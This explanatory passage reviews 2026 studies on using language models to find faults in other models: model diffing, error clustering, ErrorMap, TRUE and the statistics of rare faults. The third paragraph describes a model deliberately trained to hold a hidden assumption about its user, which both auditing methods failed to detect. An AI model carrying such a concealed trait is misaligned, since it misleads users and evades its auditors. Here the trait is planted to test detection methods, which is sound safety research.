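A language model can read hundreds of groups without tiring, and researchers can now measure its mistakes. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of a model the same 1,000 prompts. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, a program grouped the lists using an embedding, and the language model wrote one hypothesis per group. The researchers then tested every hypothesis, along with hypotheses from a sparse autoencoder, on 500 new prompts, using another language model as judge.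 Overall, the two methods were about equally accurate.

Accuracy here means how often a hypothesis identifies the right model in the cases where it applies, so guessing would give about 50 per cent. A hypothesis that one model gave unethical or dangerous advice was right every time, but applied to only 3.4 per cent of the prompts, or about 17 of the 500. Another, that a model made more factual mistakes, applied to 26.5 per cent and was right 72 per cent of the time. A reader couldn't tell from the wording of the two hypotheses how often each applied or how reliable it was.

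The researchers had trained one model to assume that its user was a woman. This was the fault they most wanted to find, but both methods missed it. Few of the prompts could have brought out the assumption, and the model seldom showed it even on those, so the answers contained little evidence of it for either software or a person to find.

Language models also propose plausible but false patterns. In Jiang and colleagues' study, a model given a set of internet comments suggested that complaints about media bias tended to occur with discussion of Russian interference in elections. When a judge labelled a sample of the comments for each topic separately, none received both labels.

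These studies used language models to interpret groups of texts, which is similar to interpreting neighbour lists but not the same task. Given "oxide" and "Xbox" as neighbours, a model may be as good as a person at inventing a connection between them. The control lists described earlier would also work for a language model and would cost very little.

### Testing a suggested cause

Grouping helps far more when many errors share a cause. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) describes simple filters that detect typical mistakes as a language model writes. For one model writing compiler code, the best three of 20 filters caught 51.7 per cent of the errors, and all 20 together caught about 74 per cent. One filter, which looked for three operations that don't exist, matched 35 per cent. By contrast, most of the confusions made by the image classifier ViT-3B occurred only once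 or twice.

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) uses a language model to group language-model errors. The grouping model compares each wrong answer with correct ones, summarises the weakness in the reasoning, and sorts the summaries into a hierarchy of categories. A person then reads a few dozen headings, but each is still a hypothesis about why the answers were wrong.

*TRUE* (2026) adds a direct test of the reasons a language model proposes for failures. The program inserts the suspected difficulty into problems that the model being tested had solved and removes it from problems that it had failed. If the model fails when a change of units is added and succeeds when it is removed, the result supports the explanation. The equivalent for images would be to add fries to a photograph of a burger or remove them.

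### Faults that leave nothing to group

*VibE* needs a performance score for every image, and InfEmbed needs the correct answers. An engineer with an unlabelled embedding of a shop's catalogue may have neither. Reviewing pairs in order of distance needs no labels, but it finds only duplicates. A language model could judge a sample of neighbour lists, and a program could group the lists the model rejects, but the groups would reflect the model's mistakes.

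Rare faults remain hard to find even with perfect labels. Wang and colleagues set a minimum of 25 images per group, partly because accuracy in a smaller group could easily be low by chance. If a fault affects one item in 10,000, a test set of 5,000 will probably contain no examples of it. An engineer would need about 250,000 labelled items to expect 25 examples, and labelling them at ten seconds each would take almost 700 hours.
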